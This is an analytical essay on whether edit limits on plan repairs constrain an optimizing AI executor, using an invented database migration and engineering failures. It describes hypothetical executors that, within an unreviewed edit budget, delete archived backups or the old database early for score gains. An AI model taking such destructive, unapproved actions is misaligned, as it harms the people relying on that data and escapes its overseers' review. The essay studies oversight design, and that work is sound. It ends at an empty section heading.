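# Does an edit limit on plan repairs limit what an optimizing AI executor can do?

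## Approved plans, repairs and edit limits

Under an edit limit, an AI system that runs into a problem while carrying out a plan people have approved may repair the plan without asking, provided the repaired plan differs from the approved one by no more than a set number of changes. The rule is based on the assumption that a plan with, say, two changed steps will turn out much like the one people reviewed. This is often true, but some steps matter far more than others, and a system that searches the permitted changes for the best-scoring one may well change one of those steps.

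The vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and running it changes some facts about the world. Loading a package, for example, requires the truck to be at the depot, and afterwards the package is on the truck. An *approved plan* is a sequence of actions that people or their checkers have reviewed and accepted, and the *executor* is the system that carries it out. A *repair* is a change the executor makes to the plan because it no longer works as approved. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) write that a new plan is needed either because the world turns out to differ from the assumptions behind the plan or because the goals change.

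Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues describe in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* how the STRIPS robot system of 1972 repaired failed plans. If retrying was no use, the planner computed a few actions leading back to a state from which the original plan could resume. The alternative to repair is replanning, which discards the old plan and computes a new one from the current situation. Fox and colleagues compared the two and found that repair kept more of the old plan and could also be quicker. In one set of runs, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%, according to figures from their work quoted in Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026).

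Calling a change a "repair" does not guarantee that the new plan will stay close to the old one, however. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three recent algorithms for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones, and shows that each uses a different definition of repair. Two are designed to change as small a part of the plan as possible. The third preserves the actions that have already run and may rewrite everything after them. Someone who reads that an executor "may repair the plan" therefore still has to find out what keeps the repaired plan near the old one.

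### Why people want repairs to stay close

In automated planning, *plan stability* means how close a new plan is to the old one. Fox and colleagues borrowed the term from control theory. They favoured stability partly for practical reasons related to planning time and plan quality. According to Talamadupula and colleagues, they also argued that a stable plan puts less cognitive load on the people watching and less strain on the program that runs the plan. This argument is strongest when those people have already put effort into checking the old plan, because they can reuse most of that work if the new plan shares most of its steps.

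Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, named this effort *reverification complexity*, meaning the work of comparing a new plan with the old one to see whether it can still run. Someone may have to tell other agents about the changes, explain them to a supervisor, or run new simulations because the planner's model of the world was incomplete. Planetary rovers are the usual example. A change to a rover's plan has to satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board, so a plan with few changes saves work in both places.

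An edit limit extends this reasoning beyond what the rover case supports. The controllers review every change, and stability shortens their review. Under an edit limit, nobody reviews changes that fall within the limit. A small number of changes is quick to check, but the claim that they need no check requires a separate argument because it depends on what the changes do.

People also want stability because others have built on the plan. Tewari's model applies a "stability price" to each unit of distance between the old plan and the new, because overseers may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it. In this model, once replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a worse old plan is that somebody depends on it. Language models are reducing the effort needed to produce a plan, so approval and reliance are now the main reasons for staying close to the old one.

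### Executors in the open agency model

Executors of this kind fit naturally into proposals that divide an AI system's work among separate parts. Eric Drexler calls his version *open agency*. Generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people select one, and task-oriented agents carry it out in incremental steps within schedules and budgets. Monitoring guides revisions. This differs from a single opaque agent that forms its own plans and acts on them, possibly in secret. In open agency, the plan is a document outside the system that runs it, so people can read it and reject it. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to how institutions run large projects, and adds that the plans can include plans for their own revision.

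Letting the executor repair the plan blurs that division, because the executor then proposes and judges changes as well as carrying them out, and the critics don't review what it writes. Sending every blocked step back to the critics would keep the roles separate, but work would stop each time a disk filled up or a flight was late. An edit limit is a compromise that lets the executor make small changes itself and sends larger ones back for approval. Drexler's proposal does not specify such a limit, but anyone who builds an open agency has to decide how much the executor may change without approval.

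Most existing safeguards for agents built on language models do not repair plans, so the question of limiting repairs rarely arises. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, reports that when a plan breaks a safety rule, nearly all the enforcement systems it covers block the action, abort the task, or log the action and continue. One system substitutes a compliant alternative, but only for the offending tool call. None writes a new stretch of plan that satisfies all the safety rules and still reaches the goal. Part of the difficulty is that repair algorithms work on formal plans, while language models write plans in ordinary prose, where it is less obvious what counts as one change. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) comes closer to a limit on repairs. Its method selects, within a set budget, the part of an agent's plan from which errors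 spread, and gives only that part and its immediate connections to a language model for correction. The budget is used to locate the fault, not to keep the repaired plan within what was approved.

### Three repair rules

"Stay close to the approved plan" can mean at least three different instructions. Let $p_0$ be the approved plan and $p$ any plan that works in the new situation. The *edit distance* $d(p, p_0)$ is the number of differences between the two. The choice of what to count as a difference has large consequences, but for now each changed, added or removed step is one edit. The score $S(p)$ measures how well $p$ meets the executor's objective, such as speed or cost.

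The *fewest-edits rule* requires the executor to choose the working plan with the smallest $d(p, p_0)$. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* uses "plan repair" in this sense, to mean a minimal modification that makes a failing plan valid again. The rule optimizes only closeness, so a repair that finishes the job in half the time has no advantage over a slower one with the same number of edits.

Under the *best-within-limit rule*, the executor chooses the working plan with the highest $S(p)$ among those with $d(p, p_0) \le k$. The number $k$ is the *edit limit*, the largest distance from the approved plan at which a repair needs no new approval. An executor that follows this rule is an *optimizing repairer*. Distance only determines which plans are allowed, so a plan with one edit is not preferred to a plan with $k$ edits for being closer to the approved plan.

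Planners have had a reason to avoid strict requirements to stay close to the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that the change in the world may have made parts of that plan impossible to keep, so a strict requirement could leave no solution. This is a defect for a planner, but it is arguably the purpose of an edit limit, since an executor with no permitted repair has to stop and ask.

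Under the *penalty rule*, the executor maximizes $S(p) - \lambda\, d(p, p_0)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per edit. Tewari's stability price is such a penalty. A revised plan's worth is its value, minus a deduction for computing it, minus the stability price times its distance from the original plan. The executor will make any edit that raises $S$ by more than the penalty, so it can make any number of edits if the gain is large enough.

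A small invented case shows how far apart the rules can come out. Suppose three repairs would work:

| Repair | Edits | Score | Score minus 3 per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 40 | 22 |

The fewest-edits rule selects A. With a limit of four edits, the best-within-limit rule selects B. With a penalty of 3 per edit, the penalty rule selects C, which has far more than four edits. No penalty selects B, because B beats A only if the penalty is below 2 and beats C only if the penalty is above about 8.7. However, any plan the penalty rule selects is also a best plan under a limit equal to its number of edits, because a better-scoring plan with no more edits would have beaten it under the penalty too.

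The confusion matters in practice because years of satisfactory experience with planners that minimize edits would be little evidence about an executor that searches the same neighbourhood of plans for the highest score. A planner that minimizes edits isn't searching for large changes in the world and makes them only by accident.

### What an edit count stands for

People who set an edit limit care about outcomes, but they count edits because the count is easy to check. The *effect* of a repair is the difference between the outcome of carrying out the repaired plan and the outcome reviewers had reason to expect from the approved plan, which can no longer run as written. This includes outcomes nobody asked for. *Leverage* is the effect of one edit.

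*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a plan from changes to the world, which it calls disruption. In its example, a truck starts at location C and has to deliver two packages. Two plans do this at the same minimal cost, but one leaves the truck at A and the other returns it to C. Six facts differ between the start and the end of the first plan, and four differ in the second. The goal doesn't mention the truck's final position, but if C is the depot, that position matters for the next day's work. The paper's measure compares the end of a plan with its beginning, whereas an effect compares the ends of two plans. The truck's position would show up in either comparison. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) had already proposed adding the difference in expected final states to the difference in actions, because a list of actions doesn't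 include the outcome.

The edit count is thus a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the effect that people want to keep small. *Goodhart's law* holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes against it. An optimizing repairer does this without ill intent. It raises the score as far as it can within the edit limit, however large the resulting effect.

Even without that pressure, similarity of actions can be a poor proxy for similarity of consequences. Talamadupula and colleagues generated 48 problems in a simulated warehouse where packages fell off their carriers and forklifts broke down. They ran one planner with three different objectives: produce any working plan, keep as many of the old plan's actions as possible, or keep as many as possible of the commitments made to other agents, such as a delivery to a packing station. Preserving actions generally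 broke the most commitments, more than starting again from scratch. They suggest this happened because the few actions that had to change could be the ones other agents were counting on, and because some preserved actions no longer achieved anything in the changed warehouse. The study covers only one planner in one purpose-built setting, but the planner broke these commitments even though its objective didn't reward breaking them. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, likewise found that repairs at equal distance from the original plan can disturb other agents by different amounts.

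### A plan to move a database

The following example is invented. A company wants to move a database to a new server, and its engineers approve a plan of eight steps:

1. Stop writes to the old database.
2. Back it up to disk A.
3. Check that backup.
4. Copy the database to a new server.
5. Check the copy.
6. Switch users over.
7. Delete the old database.
8. Report.

The executor completes step 1 and starts step 2, but disk A turns out to be full. Writes have stopped, so the company's users are waiting, and the approved plan cannot continue.

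Two repairs would work. The executor can put the backup on disk B, or it can delete the archived backups on disk A to free enough space and then continue as planned. Either way, the migration succeeds. There is a fresh backup, both checks pass, users reach the new server and the report goes out.

The two repairs nevertheless have very different outcomes. The repair with disk B puts the backup somewhere the engineers didn't expect, while the deletion permanently destroys the company's older backups. Suppose that a month later someone discovers that a fault had been corrupting records for weeks before the move. The fresh backup and the new server both contain the corrupted records, since both are copies of the old database, and step 7 has removed the original. The deleted archives might have held the last good version. The engineers had no reason to consider the archives when they approved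 the plan, because none of its eight steps touched them.

An optimizing repairer could easily choose to delete the archives rather than use disk B. Disk B may be slower, or the company may pay for it by the gigabyte, and a score based on speed and storage cost gives the archives no value. Would an edit limit allow the move to disk B but prevent the deletion?

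## Choosing what the edit limit counts

By the most common way of counting edits, the answer is no. The deletion is a smaller change than the move to disk B, so any limit that allows the move also allows the deletion, and some limits allow only the deletion. Other counts give different numbers. Planning researchers have proposed several, mostly to compare planners or to generate diverse plans. Using them to decide which repairs can skip review is new.

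### Actions removed plus actions added

The standard count comes from Fox and colleagues. It takes the actions that the new plan drops and adds the actions that it introduces. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write this distance as

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

where $\pi$ is the approved plan and $\pi'$ the repaired one. Both are multisets, meaning collections in which repeats matter. If the approved plan contains an action three times and the repaired plan contains it once, $\pi \setminus \pi'$ holds two copies and the distance rises by 2. The order of the actions makes no difference.

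In a formal plan, an action includes the objects it acts on, so a backup to disk A and a backup to disk B are different actions. Moving the backup to disk B therefore produces a surprisingly large distance. Step 2 becomes a backup to disk B and step 3 becomes a check of that backup, so the change removes two actions and adds two, for a distance of 4. Deleting the archived backups keeps all eight steps and adds one, for a distance of 1.

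A limit of 3 therefore permits the harmful deletion but forbids the harmless move to disk B. A limit of 4 permits both and a limit of 0 forbids both, but no choice of limit permits only the move. The fewest-edits rule doesn't help either, because it selects the deletion as the closer repair. An executor following that rule can destroy the archives while optimizing only for closeness.

If the distance ignores the order of steps, the executor can also make harmful changes that don't count as edits. Suppose it deletes the old database (step 7) before it switches users over (step 6). The plan still contains the same eight actions, so the distance is 0. But users are now connected to a database that no longer exists, and if the switch fails, the engineers can't send them back to it. Reordering these steps doesn't free any space on disk A, so it isn't a repair by itself. The executor can add it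 to either repair without increasing the distance, though, and would have a reason to if the company pays for the old server by the hour.

The distance also depends on how the plan's author divides the work into steps. If steps 2 and 3 were a single action, "make a checked backup on disk A", moving to disk B would take 2 edits instead of 4. If there were twelve archives and each needed its own deletion, clearing them would take 12 edits instead of 1. An executor that can write its own actions could put all twelve deletions in one script and count the script as one edit. A numerical limit therefore means little until someone fixes the list of actions the executor can use.

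### Computing the nearest repair

Finding the working plan with the smallest distance is a search problem. Saetti and Scala's method translates it into an ordinary planning problem with costs, which any planner that minimizes cost can then solve. The translation gives the planner copies of the available actions at different prices:

- Reusing a step of the approved plan costs 0.
- Using an action that the approved plan doesn't contain costs 1.
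- Using an action more often than the approved plan does costs 1 for each extra use.

After reaching the goal, the planner takes a special action that ends the real plan. It must then take a dummy "give-up" action, with a cost of 1, for each approved step it left out. Saetti and Scala prove that the lowest total cost of any solution equals the smallest possible $D$.

The move to disk B reuses six steps, which add nothing to the planner's total. The new backup and the new check add 2, and giving up the old ones adds another 2, for a total of 4. The deletion reuses eight steps and has a total of 1. If these are the only two repairs, a planner that finds the solution with the lowest total will always return the deletion.

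The method does what its designers wanted. They tested it on problems from a 2018 planning competition, changing the starting state by running one, two or five random actions. On a set of logic puzzles called Nurikabe, one planner's new plans averaged 17.0 edits from the original when it started from scratch and 2.3 when it used the translation. On another set, called Spider, the averages were 64.3 and 1.7. Anyone who has to recheck the plan therefore has far fewer changes to check. But the translation replaces the actions' original costs with 0 or 1, so adding an action that wipes a disk costs 1, the same as adding one that writes a line to a log.

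### Counting order

Patrón and Birch objected that when an action happens can drastically change a plan's outcome. Their count uses the method behind the "diff" tools that programmers use to compare files. It finds the longest sequence of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, then counts every other action as missing or extra. For the plans "A, B" and "B, A", the longest shared sequence has one action, so one action is missing and one is extra. That makes the difference 2, while the Fox distance is 0.

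Under this measure, the move to disk B still counts as 4 and the deletion of the archives still counts as 1, but deleting the old database early now counts as 2. That is an improvement, but every moved step counts the same, however far it moves and whatever depends on it, so sending the final report one step early would also count as 2. With a limit of 3, the executor can delete the archives and also delete the old database early, for a total of 3, while the move to disk B remains forbidden.

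The Levenshtein distance is similar, but it counts replacing one step with another as a single edit, as in the earlier comparison of repair rules. By this measure, the move to disk B takes 2 edits instead of 4, which is still more than the 1 edit needed for the deletion.

Patrón and Birch divide their count by the combined length of the two plans, which gives 0.25 for disk B (4 out of 16) and about 0.06 for the deletion (1 out of 17). A drawback of limiting this fraction is that it allows many more changes to a long plan than to a short one.

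### Counting commitments

People who approve a plan often care more about its commitments than its individual steps. A traveller who accepts an itinerary has agreed to a particular flight and hotel. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, call such commitments *logical slots*. They identify a flight by its route, a hotel or rental car by its city, and a group of attractions by its day. Replacing a hotel with another in the same city counts as one edit, however many lines of the itinerary change.

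In the database plan, the location of the fresh backup would be one slot. Moving it from disk A to disk B is then one edit, which seems about right, since the second changed step only follows from the first. No slot in the approved plan covers the archives, so deleting them changes none of the plan's commitments. The deletion counts as 0 edits if only changes to the approved plan's slots count, and as 1 if the new action counts as a commitment of its own.

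The *share preserved*, the fraction of the original steps or slots that survive in the new plan, has the same gap. The move to disk B preserves six of the eight steps, or 75%, while the deletion preserves 100%. Talamadupula and colleagues count only what the new plan drops when the aim is to inform other agents, but they also count additions when a supervisor needs an explanation. An edit limit replaces the supervisor's review, so it has to count additions too.

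Published work sometimes treats the share of a plan that is preserved as a sign of safety. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which tests ways for people to revise plans together with a language model, measures the fraction of a plan's parts that stay unchanged when someone revises a different part. It describes a higher fraction as "fewer unexpected side effects". That description is reasonable if "side effects" means unwanted changes to the plan. The measure doesn't cover side effects on the world, so the deletion of the archives would get a perfect score.

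When plans are written in ordinary prose, which repair counts as the smallest can also depend on how differences between texts are measured. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that repairs failed runs of language-model agents and prefers the repair that changes least. For steps with several successful candidates, two measures based on wording picked the same repair 88% of the time. Agreement with a measure based on meaning was 90% on school mathematics problems but only 52% on medical questions that required web browsing.

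Counting characters would give the right result in the database example, but only by luck. In the plan as the engineers wrote it, moving to disk B changes one letter in step 2 and leaves step 3 ("Check that backup") unchanged, while an instruction to delete the archives adds about forty characters. But changing "old" to "new" in "Delete the old database" replaces only three letters.

### Counting states of the world

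Another approach compares what happens when the plans run. *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) compares plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, and by their *causal links*, which record that one action produces a fact another action needs. These three measures can give different results. In the paper's example, three plans reach the same goals. The first two are identical when compared by actions, although the first runs its actions all at once and the second runs them in sequence. The third plan replaces two of the actions but passes through exactly the same states as the second, so those two are identical when compared by states.

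Comparing actions requires only the plans themselves, as Srivastava and colleagues note, while comparing states requires a simulator to work out what each action does. Comparing causal links requires a description of the actions' preconditions and effects. The links would show that the backup now depends on deleting the archives, but not that the company depends on the archives, because they only connect the plan's steps to each other, to the starting state and to the goal.

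For the database, the state comparison can treat a state as a list of facts such as "users are on the new server", leaving out free disk space. The approved plan passes through nine states, including the starting one. Moving to disk B leaves the first two unchanged, but all seven later states include a backup on the wrong disk. Seven states are therefore missing and seven are new, for a distance of 14. Deleting the archives also changes all seven later states and adds one more, for a distance of 15. For the first time, the harmful repair is further from the approved plan, but only because it has an extra step.

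A weakness of this count is that after one lasting difference, every later state is already new, so further changes add little or nothing. Deleting the old database early adds 2 when it is the only change, but adds nothing when combined with the move to disk B, and the total stays at 14.

Comparing only the final states, fact by fact, avoids this problem. The final state now has a checked backup on disk B instead of disk A. If "exists" and "has been checked" are separate facts for each disk, four facts differ. The count for deleting the archives depends on how the author of the list of facts chose to describe them. If the list has one fact for each of twelve archives, the deletion changes 12 facts, and a limit between 4 and 11 would permit the move to disk B and forbid the deletion. If one fact covers all the archives, the deletion changes only that fact. If the list doesn't mention them,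 it changes none. Deleting the old database early never adds to the count, because both orders of steps 6 and 7 end in the same state.

Patrón and Birch's *plan proximity* weights differences in actions and in final states equally by default, and it divides the number of changed facts by the total number of facts. Suppose the model of the company's systems has 2,000 facts, twelve of them about the archives. The move to disk B then gets a proximity of 0.87, and the deletion gets 0.97, where 1 means identical. The deletion scores higher mostly because it takes fewer edits, since losing the twelve archives changes so few of the 2,000 facts.

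The table below gives the results for the database plan. The last column shows how much deleting the old database early counts toward the edit limit when it is the only change.

| What is counted | Move to disk B | Delete archives | Delete old database early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions removed plus added (Fox) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Same, with order (Patrón and Birch) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Steps changed, added or removed (Levenshtein) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
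| Slots of the approved plan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of original steps preserved | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| States passed through | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| Facts in the final state | 4 | 0, 1 or 12 | 0 |

Every count of steps or commitments ranks deleting the archives as closer to the approved plan than the move to disk B. Adjusting the limit can't fix this, because these counts cover only what is in the plan, and the plan doesn't mention the archives. Counts of states can rank the deletion as farther away, but only if somebody thought to include the archives in the model, and that person could also have written a rule against deleting them.

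An edit count can also overstate how much a repair changes. Researchers who want a planner to produce varied plans have to watch for pointless extra steps, which can make a plan look different without changing what it achieves. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* reports that two measures of variety failed to identify plans with such steps. Under an edit limit, these steps lead to unnecessary requests for approval. For example, an executor that writes three extra lines to a log has made three edits, none of which needs review.

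### How many edits ordinary repairs need

A September 2026 travel study by Yuan and colleagues gives an idea of how large an edit limit would have to be in practice. The researchers took itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made a flight, a hotel or an attraction unavailable. The study included 500 cases with a single disruption, 125 of which had no valid solution, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once.

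The study compared three methods. The first replanned the whole trip, using a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to meet them. The second was IPyHOPPER, one of the three repair algorithms that Zaidins and colleagues examined. The third used a language model to edit the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

After a single disruption, successful full replanning made about 6.6 edits and preserved 65% of the original slots, while the two repair methods made one edit and preserved about 92%. The best version of full replanning handled 97.0% of the 500 cases correctly, one case more than IPyHOPPER, which handled 96.8%. With several disruptions, full replanning made about 9 edits and preserved 57% of the slots, while the repair methods made about 2.2 edits and preserved 86% to 87%. Full replanning's lead in success was larger here.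 Its best version solved 93% of the cases, compared with 89% for IPyHOPPER and 67% to 75.5% for direct editing.

A small repair usually exists for a disrupted plan. IPyHOPPER averaged 1.000 edits on the single disruptions it solved, so a limit of one slot would have covered practically all of those repairs. A quite tight slot limit can apparently still let an executor handle most everyday problems, at least in travel planning.

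The study doesn't show that those one-slot repairs had small effects. It measured whether the new itinerary was valid, how much of the old one survived, and how much computing the repair took. A valid itinerary had to meet the traveller's requests, preferences and budget, and its times and places had to fit together. If a replacement flight made the traveller miss a friend at the airport whom the request didn't mention, the change would still count as a successful one-edit repair. The study also didn't test an optimizing repairer, since none of its methods searched for the best score within an edit limit.

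### Equal distances between images

Researchers in image recognition faced a similar problem some years earlier. They found that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a program misidentify it. To train programs to ignore such changes, they had to define "tiny", and they generally did so by the distance between the pixel values of the original and changed pictures. One common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

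Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this distance can be a poor measure of how much a picture's content has changed. They made two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. The first was at a distance of 24.3 from the original, and the change was nearly imperceptible. The second was at a distance of 23.2, but the ball was gone and the picture showed a strawberry. A program that ignores every change up to 24.3 would therefore also miss the ball's removal.

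Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the consequences for programs that read handwritten digits. They tested several programs on images in which changing a few pixels had led people to read a different digit. Changing 20 pixels, for example, was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. An ordinary program agreed with the people on 80% of these images. A program hardened against changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38%, because it had learned to ignore the changes that altered the digit.

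One of the programs had been mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 images by hand within that bound, trying to change which digit a person would see. The program's answers matched people's on 12% of these images, and on 63% of 100 images altered by an automatic method. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the program's answer would stay the same even in cases where the right answer had changed.

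An edit limit resembles these hardened programs because it treats every plan within a certain distance of the approved one as equivalent to it. Tramèr and colleagues also consider a distance that always puts images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. They prove that constructing one is as hard as recognizing the digits perfectly, because anyone who had it could identify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. The proof concerns labels, and nobody has shown the same for plans. Still, it suggests that designing a count that reliably ranks repairs by their effects would involve much of the work of predicting those effects, which an edit limit is supposed to avoid.

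### Two small changes that people accepted

Engineering has well-documented cases of small changes with very large effects. In the following two, people accepted the change for practical reasons, and nobody was searching for one with a large effect.

In July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on these rods. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. The structural engineers' office reviewed and stamped the drawings.

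If parts count like actions in the Fox distance, the change has a distance of only 3 per hanger, because each hanger loses one rod and gains two. But the lower walkway now hung from the beams of the upper one. If each walkway puts a load $P$ on a connection, the change raised the load on the upper connection from $P$ to $2P$. The US National Bureau of Standards, in its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), found that the change had essentially doubled the load on those connections, and that the original connections were already too weak to meet the city's building code. The small change was disastrous partly because the approved design had no spare strength at those connections.

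The second case involves OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In 2006, a maintainer of the Debian operating system disabled two lines of OpenSSL's code because a debugging tool had warned that they used uninitialized memory. The maintainer had first asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, where a developer's reply favoured removing them. Both lines contained the same instruction, which mixed a block of data into the random number generator, but they were in different functions. Removing one did little harm, but the generator received nearly all of its unpredictable input through the other.

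Without that line, practically the only thing that varied was the identification number of the running program, which had at most 32,768 values. For a given kind of computer and type of key, an attacker could generate every possible key and try each one. The software otherwise worked normally, and the keys looked like any others, so the fault lasted about twenty months. In May 2008, Debian's security advisory DSA-1571 advised users to replace all the keys that the affected versions had generated, because the old keys would still be easy to guess after the corrected software was installed. The harmless removal and the disastrous one changed the same number of lines.

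## Why an optimizer finds the small edits that change the most

Unlike the people behind the walkway and OpenSSL changes, an optimizing repairer compares the permitted changes and keeps the ones that raise its score most. When edits are limited, it favours changes that achieve a lot with few edits.

### Gain per edit

Suppose the executor is considering several changes to a plan. Change $i$ would raise the score by $g_i$ and take $c_i$ edits, and the gains simply add up. Under an edit limit of $k$, the executor's problem is

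$$\max \sum_i g_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le k$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the executor makes change $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is known as the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack in a bag of fixed size. If every change takes one edit, the solution is to rank the changes by gain and make the top $k$. If some take more edits than others, the executor can rank them by $g_i / c_i$, the gain per edit, and work down the list. That ranking can go slightly wrong at the end, when the next change needs more edits than remain.

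An executor might have five possible changes, each needing one edit, with gains of 100, 20, 6, 5 and 1. Without a limit, it makes all five, for an average gain of 26.4. With a limit of two edits, it makes the first two, and the average rises to 60. With a limit of one, it makes only the change worth 100. A tighter limit reduces the total gain but raises the average gain per edit, because the executor drops the changes with the smallest gains first.

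The limit therefore works like a penalty on each edit. With a limit of two, using an edit on the change worth 6 would mean giving up the one worth 20, so the executor acts as if each edit carried a penalty somewhere between 6 and 20. Somebody chooses the penalty under the penalty rule, but under an edit limit it follows from the scarcity of edits and rises as the limit falls.

In the database example, the move to disk B takes four edits by the standard count and the deletion of the archives takes one. If the executor could use edits for other improvements, the move has to raise the score enough to make up for the three extra edits it takes.

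In real plans, the effect of two edits together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Changing the backup to disk B is useless unless the check changes too, so the executor has to consider the two edits as a pair. Some edits are harmful only in combination. Skipping a check may do no damage if the copy is sound, and using a less reliable copying method may do none if somebody checks the result, but the two together can lose data.

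### A plan of 100 steps

Gain is how much an edit changes the score, and leverage is how much it changes the outcome, so the two can differ. The worst case is an executor that seeks large effects for their own sake, because gain and leverage are then the same.

In a hypothetical plan of 100 steps, the effects of edits add up. Editing any one of 95 steps has an effect of 1, and editing any one of another four has an effect of 10. The remaining step is a *critical step*, meaning a step at which a small change can greatly alter the outcome, and editing it has an effect of 1,000. Editing a step chosen at random has a median effect of 1 and a mean effect of (95 × 1 + 4 × 10 + 1,000) / 100 = 11.35. The table also includes a plan with the same total effect spread equally over its steps.

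| | Limit of 1 edit | Limit of 3 edits | Effect removed by cutting the limit from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits (mean effect) | 11.35 | 34.05 | 67% |
| Edits chosen for their effect | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2% |
| Any edits, if all leverages are equal | 11.35 | 34.05 | 67% |

If the executor edits at random, cutting the limit to a third cuts the average effect to a third, as people expect. If it seeks the largest effect, it edits the critical step first, and its remaining edits each add little. Editing all 100 steps would have an effect of 1,135, and editing the critical step alone achieves 88% of that. Forbidding edits to the critical step would reduce the effect far more than lowering the limit would, because three edits could then achieve an effect of only 30.

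Random edits rarely reveal this, because 95% of them have an effect of 1, and even three made together miss the critical step 97% of the time. But the executor can find that step with little search. It can simulate an edit to each of the 100 steps in turn, or simulate 100 random edits and keep the one with the largest effect, which finds the critical step 63% of the time.

### How many repairs the limit permits

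A limit of three edits sounds restrictive, but it permits an enormous number of plans. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and the executor could replace each one with any of 49 alternatives. The number of plans with exactly $k$ replacements is

$$\binom{200}{k} \times 49^k$$

This gives 9,800 plans with one replacement, about 48 million with two, and about 150 billion with three. Most of these plans won't work. But if one in a billion works and causes a particular kind of harm, we should expect about 150 such plans among those with exactly three replacements.

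Lowering the limit helps more here than in the 100-step plan. Cutting it from three replacements to one reduces the number of possible plans by a factor of about 16 million. If one plan in a billion causes the harm, the remaining plans are very unlikely to include one that does. A lower limit therefore helps prevent damage that needs an unlucky combination of edits, but not damage that a single edit can cause.

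An executor can search 150 billion plans without examining each one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper about fooling image recognition programs by changing a few pixels, includes a calculation of how much a simple search can achieve. An attacker may change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, and the attack succeeds if those 20 include at least 10 of the 50 pixels that help. If the attacker tries random sets of pixels without learning from the results, at most about one try in 70 million succeeds. If the attacker instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps each swap that brings success closer, the search takes about 300 steps. The second method also picks pixels at random, so it is faster only because it keeps the helpful swaps.

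A search that tests one edit at a time needs each helpful edit to show some benefit by itself. If a repair helps only when all three of its edits are in place, the first two bring no improvement to guide the search.

### When a harmful repair gets chosen

The main objection is that a harmful repair can exist without the executor choosing it. Most edits with very large effects would also make the plan fail to meet its objective. If the executor leaves out the step that copies the database, for example, the new server is empty and the migration fails. That repair would rank near the bottom under any sensible scoring rule.

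The objection is correct, and it also applies to the count of repairs. If harm is unrelated to the score, the best-scoring repair is no more likely to be harmful than a random one that works, even if there are 150 harmful repairs. In the 100-step plan, an executor whose score is unrelated to the effect has a 1% chance of editing the critical step with one edit, the same as an executor that edits at random. Optimization adds to the danger only if harmful repairs tend to score well, which can happen in three ways.

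The unwanted effect may itself help the objective. When the executor deletes the archives, their loss frees the space on disk A. No version of this repair makes room for the backup and keeps the archives where they are.

The unwanted effect may also be a by-product of an edit that raises the score. Suppose the executor saves an hour by skipping the check of the new copy (step 5). If the copy is faulty, nobody finds out before step 7 deletes the original. A faulty copy adds nothing to the score, but skipping the check to save time creates the risk that a fault goes undetected.

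Finally, the harmful repair may take fewer edits than the careful one. Suppose the move to disk B scores 12 and the deletion of the archives scores 10. Without a limit, the executor chooses disk B. If the limit is three edits and the move takes more, the executor deletes the archives instead, so the limit itself causes the harm.

We should expect this fairly often, partly because an edit that changes nothing in the world can't improve a score that depends on the world. By ranking repairs by gain, the executor discards those with no effect and keeps those that change something. A large effect may be welcome, as when a repair halves the duration of a job. The danger comes from anything else the repair changes that the score leaves out.

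In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that every score leaves something out, because nobody can translate everything a developer intends into a formal objective. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. They therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI systems during training. That conclusion also assumes that the gap between the stated and the intended objective becomes harmful under strong optimization, which they consider likely but do not measure. The edit-limit argument needs only the premise that the score is incomplete, as it is in the database example.

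### Indifference and concealment

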